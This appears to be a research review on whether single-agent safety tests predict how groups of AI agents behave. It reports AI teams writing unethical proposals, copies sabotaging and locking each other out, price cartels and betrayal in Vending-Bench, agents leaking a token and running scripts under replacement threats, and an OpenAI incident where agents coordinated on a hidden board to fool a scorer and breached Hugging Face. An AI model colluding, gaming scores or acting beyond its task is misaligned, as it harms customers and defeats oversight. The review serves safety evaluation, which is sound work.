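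Akkil and colleagues ran each condition "several times", without saying how many, and report one representative run of each. They say each town's general pattern was consistent across runs, though the numbers varied, and that the results should not be read as causal claims about the models. They work for Emergence AI, which builds AI applications for businesses. They argue for testing whole populations of agents on platforms like theirs and for software checks that block forbidden actions, so the company may benefit if customers agree.

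Emergence released a sequel in September 2026. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, describes a 16-day trial with seven identical worlds run by different models. The researchers staged events such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. In one case, agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. Barkley does not say how many times, if any, the trial was repeated. Repeating it would be expensive, since the agents made more than 850,000 calls to their models, according to a Bulgarian news report, *Нова притеснителна симулация*.

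The Bulgarian report adds that a town of Grok agents again ended on the fourth day, after the agents failed to cooperate and ran out of energy. It also describes how language changed differently in each town. Copies of GPT-5.5 dropped grammar and shortened their messages, while copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote wordy messages full of jargon. These changes may be private conventions like those of the Hanabi programs. A tester could find out by moving an agent to another town and checking whether it understands its new neighbors.

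## Whether well-behaved agents stay well-behaved in teams

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Anthropic, found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that teams of some Claude models were much less careful than a single agent. A company that has tested a model alone and found that it turns down harmful requests therefore can't assume that a team of copies will be at least as careful, even though each copy could catch what the others miss.

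### Twelve tasks that reward bad conduct

Shen and colleagues gave a model twelve tasks, each in two forms, once as a single agent and once as a team whose members had different roles, messaged each other and worked toward a common goal. Their main results are for Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025. In every task, harmful choices could improve the business result.

Ten of the tasks were requests to a consulting firm, each based on conduct that a US federal agency had acted against. In one, a bank asked how to earn more from its loans. This task is based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle claims that it charged minority borrowers more. Each agent in the consulting team had a role, such as research director, cost analyst or web-search intern, and emailed the agents on its contact list. The agent acting as communication director wrote the final proposal.

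Language models graded the proposals from 0 to 1 on business value and on ethics. The ethics rubric came from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, so the ethics score measures how closely a proposal follows Anthropic's own standard.

The other two tasks were to write software. In one, the program had to recommend 50 news articles to get as many views as possible, from a collection in which false articles tended to get more views than true ones. In the other, the program chose which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping costs down. A project manager split the work among coding agents, who approved each other's code. For these tasks, the ethics score came from running the program and counting the false articles it recommended or the sepsis cases it missed.

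On average across the tasks, teams did better than single agents on business and worse on ethics. The loan task had one of the largest gaps. Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target the bank's most profitable customers, who were often poor, and proposed services to improve customers' finances. The team proposed finding customers in low-income zip codes, offering them loans with automatic refinancing, and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators.

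The business rubric exaggerates the contrast because graders must mark down a proposal that swaps the client's problem for a more ethical one. Refusals therefore lose business points but get very high ethics scores, and single agents refused more often than teams. But when Shen and colleagues removed all the refusals, the ethics gap on the original scale of 1 to 7 fell only from 2.92 points to 2.27.

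People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them. The raters had to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, so cautious wording earned no credit. They gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the language-model graders. Only one person, who was not an ethics specialist, rated each proposal. Even so, a gap this wide is hard to explain as a quirk of the language-model graders.

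### Narrow subtasks and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found that one cause of the problem was the division of labor. Agents with broad roles in the consulting team raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, did them without considering their purpose. A single agent, which saw the whole request, almost always discussed the ethics.

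The software followed the same pattern. In 30 of 50 runs of the news task, the single agent combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a rule that filtered out sensational headlines. The team used a language model without such safeguards in 37 of 50 runs.

In one team, an agent wrote documentation that listed minimizing misinformation as a goal, but another agent wrote ranking code that put the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. False articles made up 88 percent of that program's recommendations, compared with 20 percent for a single agent's program. Both exceeded the client's limit of 5 percent. The ranking order looks more like a bug than a decision to mislead readers, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that agents can behave badly because they lack ability.

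The other cause was that objections had no effect. Some agents in the consulting team emailed ethical concerns to colleagues, who ignored the emails and then stopped writing to the objectors. The communication director heard mostly from agents who were still contributing, so a refusal by one member rarely became a refusal by the team. Other agents went along with a harmful idea but added caveats. Code reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the code. In one case, a reviewer accepted a strategy that contradicted its own, more balanced design.

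The number of refusals needed to stop a job can affect a team's behavior more than how often its members refuse. Suppose each of five agents independently refuses a harmful job half of the time. The team refuses 3 percent of the time if all five must refuse to stop the job, and 97 percent of the time if one refusal is enough. The teams in the consultancy were much closer to the first case.

Agents in a team sometimes object to misbehavior even after it has spread. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open math problems. One agent found a way to cheat the scoring system, and the method spread through a shared library and then through messages. Some agents hesitated at first but joined in as competition increased. Other agents later challenged the cheating. No person had prompted the cheating or the challenge.

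### The gap depends on the model

Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.5, a model released later in 2025 that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. The table shows how far the team's ethics score fell below the single agent's, and how much the single agent's score rose with the newer model.

| Tasks | Team's shortfall, Opus 4.1 | Team's shortfall, Opus 4.5 | Single agent's gain with Opus 4.5 |
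|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Sepsis | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| News | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

On the consulting tasks, the two models' solo ethics scores differed by 0.07, too little to distinguish from chance, but their teams' scores differed by 0.50. A company comparing solo scores would have had almost no reason to prefer either model. On the news task, the solo scores predicted the difference between the teams, because both models' scores rose by the same amount from solo to team.

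These are averages, and some Opus 4.5 teams still wrote proposals with very low ethics scores on tasks about a car plant and an election. Measuring how often a team does something seriously wrong would take many more than the 15 runs each consulting task received.

The results for other models are mixed. Claude Sonnet 4 showed large gaps like Opus 4.1's. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but its single agents already scored low on ethics, so its teams had less room to score lower. OpenAI didn't train its models on Claude's constitution, so the researchers also graded them with a rubric based on OpenAI's published rules. Under that rubric, single agents and teams differed in only some scenarios, including the loan task. Teams of GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format, which made them worse at business than one agent. Such coordination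 failures also limit a team's ability to produce effective harmful proposals.

Shen and colleagues generated 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, varying who reported to whom, who could email whom, and how specialized the roles were. These differences had little effect on the scores, but the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics had a large one. In the software tasks, Opus 4.1 teams of two, four and eight agents scored between about 0.75 and 0.85 on ethics, compared with about 0.95 for one agent, so most of the drop came in going from one agent to two. If this holds more widely, a developer could learn a lot from testing one small team for each model, though testing single agents would not be enough.

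### Copies with conflicting instructions

The agents in these teams shared a goal. In an August 2026 experiment, Anthropic instead gave three copies of a Claude model conflicting instructions. Each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. Each episode lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

All the tested models soon treated the other agents as deliberately obstructive. They sabotaged each other's work, shut each other out of the shared machine, and disguised their own programs to protect them. Some agents gave up and refused to escalate.

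With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce that all three copies accepted. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent winning by force or with no settlement. But in some Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 runs that ended in a truce, one agent first locked the others out and later restored their access. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action sooner.

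In many of the truces, the agents apologized in writing, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to step in. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest over which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their instructions. One contestant's notes show it looking for criteria that would seem neutral but favor its own language. The contests were a more orderly ending, but the agents were deciding among themselves whose instructions to drop.

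Each instruction was harmless, and an agent tested alone on rewriting the software would have had no rival to sabotage. The experiment can't show how often real agents end up in such conflicts, since Anthropic built the conflict into every run. Anthropic says behavior it had seen in real use inspired the design.

### Sellers that match prices

In the same report, Anthropic describes a pricing game among three to eight agents. Each sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price, and had instructions to maximize its own profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition. In the simplest version, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so rivals undercut each other until the price is close to cost.

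When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct means of communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

The agreements on minimum prices are clear evidence of collusion. The price matching through the board is weaker evidence, because identical sellers in a competitive market also charge the same price. Prices further above cost would be stronger evidence of collusion, but Anthropic does not give the prices that the agents reached without a private channel.

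A test of one seller would not reveal this behavior. Suppose the product costs $10 and customers will pay up to $20. A lone seller told to maximize its profit should charge $20, and a tester would mark that as correct. If four sellers all charge $20, their customers lose the benefit of competition, even though each seller is doing what it would do alone.

Copies of the same agent do not always cooperate, even when cooperating would benefit them. When Anthropic had copies play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards.

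### A secret and a forum

TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* gives the main results of trials by the software company AE Studio in which outside agents applied the pressure. The tested agent had to repair a faulty pricing service while keeping an access token secret. The 24 other agents on a forum had the solution, but to get in, the tested agent had to hand over the token and run an unfamiliar script. The trials were inspired by the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents that had gathered on what Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls a secret message board.

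In 181 trials with this forum, agents gave up the token 15 percent of the time and ran the script 24 percent of the time. With an ordinary help forum, the figures were 2 percent and zero. Pressure from the user's side also made agents more likely to run the script. Among those told that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed, 34 percent ran it, compared with 19 percent of those not threatened.

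Models varied widely around this average. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for much of the leaking, while GPT-6.1-Sol refused in all 50 of its trials, though 50 trials are too few to rule out a true leak rate of a few percent. HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* reports that the providers' content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the overall rate doesn't cover all nine models equally.

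HeadTopics also describes 49 runs in which the instructions did not explicitly mention the forum. Agents opened it in 80 percent of these runs and signed up in 59 percent. Three agents (about 6 percent) posted the token, and five ran the script.

Agents seldom reported what they had done unless asked. Of the 43 that gave up the token, 8 told the user unprompted and all 43 admitted it when asked. Of the 117 that ran the script, 15 told the user unprompted and 109 admitted it when asked. These totals are higher than 181 trials could produce at the reported rates, so they must include other runs.

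Both articles are secondhand accounts, and neither makes clear whether the token was also demanded in the ordinary forum. If it wasn't, the difference between 15 and 2 percent may come from the demand alone, and a single stranger asking for the token might have had the same effect as a crowd of 24. In either case, the trials show that a test without the forum could badly mislead a company about whether its agent keeps secrets.

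### Moral judgments and safety instructions

Being in a group can also change the moral judgments agents give, even when they have nothing to gain. *MAEBE* (Multi-Agent Emergent Behavior Evaluation, 2025) compares isolated models with ensembles on questions about the greatest good, and concludes that the ensembles' moral reasoning can't be predicted directly from the isolated models' answers. Peer pressure drew ensemble members toward agreement, even when a supervising agent guided the discussion.

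They also found that the moral preferences of both single agents and ensembles shifted a lot with the wording of the question, particularly on whether it is acceptable to harm some people to help more. This sensitivity weakens the case against forecasting, because a solo measurement that changes with the wording will predict another solo measurement poorly, let alone a group's behavior.

Instructions meant to make each agent safer can make the group behave worse. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, simulated groups of ten agents and varied how many were instructed to behave ethically. An index measured unhealthy group behavior, such as suppressing dissent. When the simulations ran in English, the index fell by 1.8 standard deviations as more agents got these instructions. In Japanese, it rose by 0.8 standard deviations, which Fukui calls "alignment backfire".

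Fukui then extended the work to 16 languages. The instructions helped as expected in eight of them and had no effect or a harmful one in the other eight. The benefit in English held across all three model families he tested, but the harm in Japanese depended on the model. The Japanese result comes from a fairly small first study and is only just statistically significant, so the finding that the benefit varies by language is better supported than the claim that the instructions do harm. The instructions were part of the prompt, so the result may not apply to safety training.

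### Whether one agent would have done the same

Shen and colleagues conclude from such results that "alignment does not compose by default". *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* reports conformity, deference to authority and collusion-like behavior in several kinds of groups, and concludes that safeguards on each agent cannot prevent these risks on their own. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) agrees with Bisconti and colleagues that well-behaved systems can form harmful collectives, and adds that even a well-behaved collective can cause harm once it interacts with people and institutions.

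A team of agents can resist correction even when no agent misbehaves. In an invented example, two agents each stop working as soon as a person tells them to, and each also has the job of restarting the other if it goes down. If the person stops one, the other restarts it. Each agent accepts correction when tested alone, but the person can stop the pair only by stopping both at once. A tester could have predicted this from single agents by showing each one a stopped teammate and recording what it did.

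In these experiments, a team can behave worse than a single agent because the agents influence each other in ways that no solo test could reveal, or because the single agent was in a different situation. To separate these explanations, a tester has to give a lone agent the same role, information and pressure that a member of the team had. The table lists what each study compared and a single-agent test that would help separate them.

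| Study | What the group or situation was compared with | Useful single-agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | One agent with the whole task | One agent with a member's subtask, or with the emails its director received |
| Anthropic, conflicting instructions | Other Claude models in the same conflict | One agent whose work a script keeps undoing |
| Anthropic, pricing | The same game without a private channel | One seller shown a scripted board of prices |
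| AE Studio | An agent with an ordinary forum | One agent facing the same demand from one stranger |
| *MAEBE* | Isolated agents | One agent shown scripted answers from peers |
| Fukui | Groups with fewer instructed agents | One instructed agent in each language |

Shen and colleagues controlled for some of the differences between single agents and teams. They gave their single consultant a list of the team's roles and told it to simulate a discussion before writing, so role-playing alone probably doesn't explain the gap. They also gave the single coding agent extra steps, since it had more work to do. But the single agent always knew the whole request, while some team members knew only part of it. A web-search intern agent that looks up average incomes by zip code without objecting would very likely do the same if tested alone on that task. If so, the failure comes from what the agent was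 told, and a tester could measure it in one agent.

For a stricter check, a tester could save the emails sent to the communication director in one team run, give them to a single copy of the model along with the director's instructions, and have it write the proposal many times. If it usually wrote the same harmful plan, a single agent's response to those emails would explain the last step of the failure. If it usually refused, the tester would have to look for a cause beyond the emails.

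AE Studio's trials come closest to including the control, because they score only one agent and vary the forum around it. Anthropic used a similar design to measure how easily an agent is fooled. One agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, relying on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could have caught the liar by comparing them. As the scout lied more often, accuracy stayed at about 0.85 for Mythos 5 and fell to 0.62 for the Sonnet models. A forecaster could use accuracy at different rates of lying to estimate how far false reports would spread in a group.

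The Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 results therefore show that, for at least some models, ordinary safety scores for individual agents are not enough to certify a team. We don't yet know whether better single-agent tests could replace team tests, because none of the experiments on teams, conflicts or prices compared forecasts from such tests with what the group did. Replaying emails to a single model also requires a recorded team run, and a model that answered those emails differently would have received different ones in the next round.

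## What the agent incidents of 2026 show

In those experiments, researchers put agents into groups on purpose. In July 2026, agents that were supposed to work alone contacted each other on their own initiative, first in a single-agent evaluation at OpenAI and then in one at the UK AI Security Institute. Each agent had its own task.

### The message board

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a known weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own isolated environment. Many of them had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI notes in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

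Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed that other agents were using the same internal service to download software packages. On July 8, one agent left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety. Over six days at OpenAI, the three researchers analyzed the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the board, sending over 70,000 messages and files. Around 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI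 had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. Submitting the flags would have earned them a perfect score, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify flags obtained by cheating. They divided up the work of fooling it instead. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received work from this newcomer, directly or through others.

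The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project, because agents looked for private data on the site that might show how the scoring worked. On July 11, one agent found a way to read data from the site's servers, and another reproduced the finding and posted it. The share of active agents taking part then rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent, with about 700 agents joining in total. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20.

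### Why agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives. Information about the scorer or access to it was a motive for 97 agents, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Another agent had assigned the work to 25 of them, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

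One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles the peer pressure in the laboratory experiments, but judging by the counts, most agents seem to have joined mainly because they thought the attack would help them cheat. They had learned of that opportunity from other agents, so the group still mattered. It's hard to tell from the record whether they would have held back if someone had posted the same finding and nobody else had acted on it, because the finding appeared and other agents began acting on it within hours of each other.

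Some agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own attempts so that others could learn from the results, which would make no sense for an agent working alone. Other agents pressed those that hesitated to go ahead, and one reasoned, "We should obey collective." However, many of these volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing a flag they had not earned. One described its own utility as "maybe already near zero", so by its own estimate it had little to lose by giving up.

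The group occasionally restrained its members too. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped it. But ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part. They found between three and six that considered alerting a person, but none that tried.

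### What the agents could do together

The group's clearest gain in capability was learning about the scoring process. OpenAI's system shut an agent down when it submitted its answer, so an agent working alone could not see what happened next and use that information. On the board, agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the others after their own runs had ended. Wijk and colleagues believe that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached several of the group's milestones.

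There is less evidence about whether one agent could have broken into Hugging Face. Agents did build on each other's discoveries, and some took on coordinating the rest. But nobody has published a comparison with single agents given the same total budget. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) acknowledges that the group in Anthropic's search for software flaws had no clear cost advantage within the same code. He expects real attacks to benefit more from cooperation, because many agents can act before the defenders respond, and agents can learn what to look for from each other's discoveries. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the July records alone how large the benefit was.

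### How much the agents brought with them

The figure of over 90 percent covers only agents that had already found the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6 percent of them. Anderson argues that an agent would have been unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so these agents may have been easier to persuade than others. The group may have given them a justification for what they were already doing.

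OpenAI's figures support this explanation. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. Agents were also more likely to take part when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

Agents had also broken rules alone, so their readiness to cheat did not depend on the group. On May 8, two months before the attack, an agent in training could not reach the files it needed for a spreadsheet task and tried to break through the package service to the internet. OpenAI had not yet seen any agents communicating there.

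Training may also explain the readiness to cooperate. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, and believes they generalized this to unauthorized channels. Agents in training were already leaving each other notes in May, and the internal research model was trained while a board for such notes existed. OpenAI's review of one training run found that unauthorized communication stayed about equally common but became more serious. OpenAI erased the old messages when it replaced the package service on July 6. Agents had set up two new boards by the end of July 8, and the founder of the larger one did not know about the other. That agents separately invented two boards within hours suggests that copies of the model shared a habit of creating them.

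Anderson reports that OpenAI also thinks its training of agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more likely to defer to others. This would help explain how the group formed, but it isn't evidence that the group had no effect, because a tendency to defer makes no difference until another agent tells the agent what to do.

The incident is poor evidence of how often agents in ordinary use would attack infrastructure outside their task. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity because it wanted to measure what the models could do. The agents also lacked the instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to make such attacks fell to less than 1 percent of its previous level when OpenAI used its production software and instructions. Those experiments don't show how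 far an attack would spread if one began.

### The British runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller case later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which it gave agents, running on seven models, a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. The agents had open access to the internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of their 43 runs, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of their 35 runs.

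In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, using fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused to approve it. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and other material. Later agents found and used these.

The AISI case is weaker evidence of a group effect than the OpenAI case. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and AISI does not report that agents acted because their peers were doing the same. Mistakes in some prompts also led agents to believe they had to go beyond the challenge's limits to solve it, although agents misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote on his blog that attacks on real targets were unsurprising given that the agents had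 open internet access and the filters were off.

The runs show how a single-agent evaluation can become a group evaluation without the tester noticing. If later agents used what earlier ones had left behind, the 10 runs were not independent. The rate of about 8 percent (10 of 122) may therefore overstate how often an agent would behave this way with no traces to find. Because Mythos 5 comes from a different developer, unsanctioned cooperation is less likely to be a quirk of OpenAI's training. Anderson wants to know whether Anthropic, too, trains its models to work under a coordinating agent. He would find that less worrying than if the models had learned to cooperate as a general strategy for getting results.

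### What a test of one agent could have revealed

Testing agents one at a time could have revealed their readiness to cheat. The tester would need to give one agent an impossible task, a long time to work on it and the same weak safeguards, then record what it tried. Even if only 1 percent of agents attacked the systems around them, 500 trials would have a 99 percent chance of catching at least one. When OpenAI reviewed its training records after the incident, it found that both cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during training.

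A tester could also have measured part of the social response by showing one agent a page of messages from others and recording whether it joined in. But this would not have shown how the group's behavior spread. The messages that drew in hundreds of agents on July 11 depended on a discovery made that morning, which depended on three days of earlier messages. To calculate the spread from one agent's responses, a tester would have had to anticipate what the agents would discover and write. No single-agent test could have measured what the group achieved by pooling its findings, either. Anderson similarly accepts that a single-agent evaluation might in theory produce the same bad conduct, but not that it could show how a group would develop or what it would be able to do.

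The public record does not show how large the group effect was. Wijk and colleagues examined only agents that had used the board, so they could not compare these with agents that had the same impossible tasks but never found it. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Its summaries may therefore have made the agents' cooperation look more impressive than it was.

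The influence of training is also uncertain, because the evidence comes from OpenAI alone. The company limited the outside investigation to June 26 through July 13 and to seven questions, none about how the behavior arose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to trace misbehavior to particular training runs and examine whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. In the British case, AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

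The most useful missing experiment would give copies of the internal research model the same tasks with and without the board. Wijk and colleagues could not query that model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not either.

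## Testing groups of agents before release

In July, OpenAI and AISI both saw groups of agents form by accident, but developers seldom study groups on purpose before they release a model. They publish most of their safety results in a system card, a report released with the model. In August 2026, Anderson found only one test of interacting agents in system cards, Vending-Bench Arena, apart from some basic tests of what Claude Opus 5 agents can do as a team.

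That list omits a comparison in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic tested a single agent and a team on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The single agent got 83.73 percent right and the team 86.57 percent. But this test also measures capability, so it doesn't show whether agents behave worse together, which was the problem in July.

After the recent incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low in its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Raising the rating did not itself add a test. The same card's cyber tests include ExploitGym, which OpenAI's agents were taking when they set up their message board.

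### Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, first built a test for one agent. In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, an agent gets $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers. Its score is how much money it has at the end. In the group version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other, trade and send money. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, each agent knows that its rivals are AI agents, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs which machine.

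The prompt also threatens underperforming agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on the Mythos Preview system card. The test includes no instruction to misbehave. In a talk reported by the conference organizer AI Engineer (2026), Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs explained that an ordinary goal such as making money can make unacceptable strategies attractive, and the test shows which ones an agent finds.

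Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a round between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised they would all sell out at a profit within days. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

Sol ended the round with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. On the solo test, Opus 5 had the highest average score of any model, $11,182. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) both report this solo figure as its result against competitors. A forecast from solo scores would have put Opus 5 ahead of Sol. It finished about $400 behind, a gap that could easily be luck.

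Behavior in these tests changes a lot from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors had, and that it also performed worse. Anthropic had traced the earlier misconduct to business training and to training that taught Claude to resist hostile agents. Anderson writes that the misconduct disappeared when Anthropic left out both kinds of training for Opus 4.8, but this is slightly overstated, since the model still joined cartels.

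Much of this behavior returned in the next model. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in an Arena against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer to dictate the competitor's prices. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Twelve runs are enough to show a serious problem, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 43 to 95 percent.

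These results contradict Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5 less directly than they seem to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports "no new concerning alignment properties", but it compares Opus 5 with Fable 5, which had already formed cartels. TechFeed contrasts the cartel with a separate claim that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among Anthropic's recent models. However, a model can have a low average rate over many tests and a high rate in one kind of situation.

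It is hard to say how much the live rivals add. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, an undated trade article from Retail Systems, reports that misconduct is more pronounced in the Arena than in the solo test. Some of the difference may come from the prompt, because telling an agent that it is in a contest for survival only makes sense if it has rivals. A tester could learn a good deal by sending one agent a scripted email that proposes a minimum price, then recording whether it agrees and whether it keeps its word. Unlike scripted emails, the Arena also shows, for example, how rivals respond to a betrayal and how the first agent then reacts.

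### Too many groups to test

Suppose a developer wants to test groups of ten agents drawn from five models. If only the number of agents on each model matters, there are

C(14, 4) = 1,001

possible mixtures. If each of the ten agents also has its own role, there are 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, ways to assign models to roles. If each model can have any of three prompts and roles don't matter, there are about 2 million mixtures. Different tools, networks and memories multiply these numbers again.

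Each mixture also needs many runs. If a group fails with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

The table applies this to several numbers of runs. The last column uses TechFeed's figure of 60 to 100 million tokens per run of Vending-Bench 2.

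| Runs with no failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.3 to 0.5 billion |
| 20 | 14% | 1.2 to 2 billion |
| 300 | 1% | 18 to 30 billion |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 180 to 300 billion |

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports headline scores based on five runs per model. Five runs can give a rough idea of average earnings, but a model that cheats in a third of runs would have a 13 percent chance of cheating in none of the five.

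Even after 3,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. If 10,000 such groups each did one job a day, that rate would produce about ten failures a day. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, 3,000 runs would cost $180,000 to $300,000 for one mixture and $180 million to $300 million for all 1,001 mixtures. These estimates are based on the tokens a single agent uses, and a group of ten would use more.

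Each run has to be a separate group. Ten agents in one run can influence each other, so 3,000 agents in 300 groups give only 300 independent observations, and the limit rises from 0.1 to 1 percent. The runs also have to be isolated from each other, which AISI's were not.

### Testing in four stages

When testers can't run every possible group, the evidence favors starting with measurements of single agents, which take fewer resources, and saving live group tests for cases where those measurements predict group behavior poorly.

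The first stage measures how one agent responds to others. The tester gives the agent the prompt and tools it will have after release, and varies what it learns about its peers: how many have acted, which models they run on, what they are asking for, and what happened in earlier rounds. The tester also records how often the agent starts trouble itself. The scripted teammates in the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark are a useful example of how to measure an agent's responses, but not of how to measure how often it starts trouble.

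This stage is feasible for a single yes-or-no decision without memory. Suppose ten agents each run on one of five models, and each learns only how many of its nine peers on each model have acted. That makes 2,002 possible situations, so 200 queries per situation for each model comes to about 2 million queries. At 500 tokens per query, this is about a billion tokens, as many as 10 to 17 runs of Vending-Bench 2 use. The measurements cover all 1,001 mixtures of the five models.

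A bad result here is enough to stop a release. If an agent usually joins three peers in an attack, the developer has found a problem without testing a group. A good result is weaker evidence, because the test covers only the situations the tester thought of. The test also can't show what a group could do by pooling discoveries, as the agents on OpenAI's message board did.

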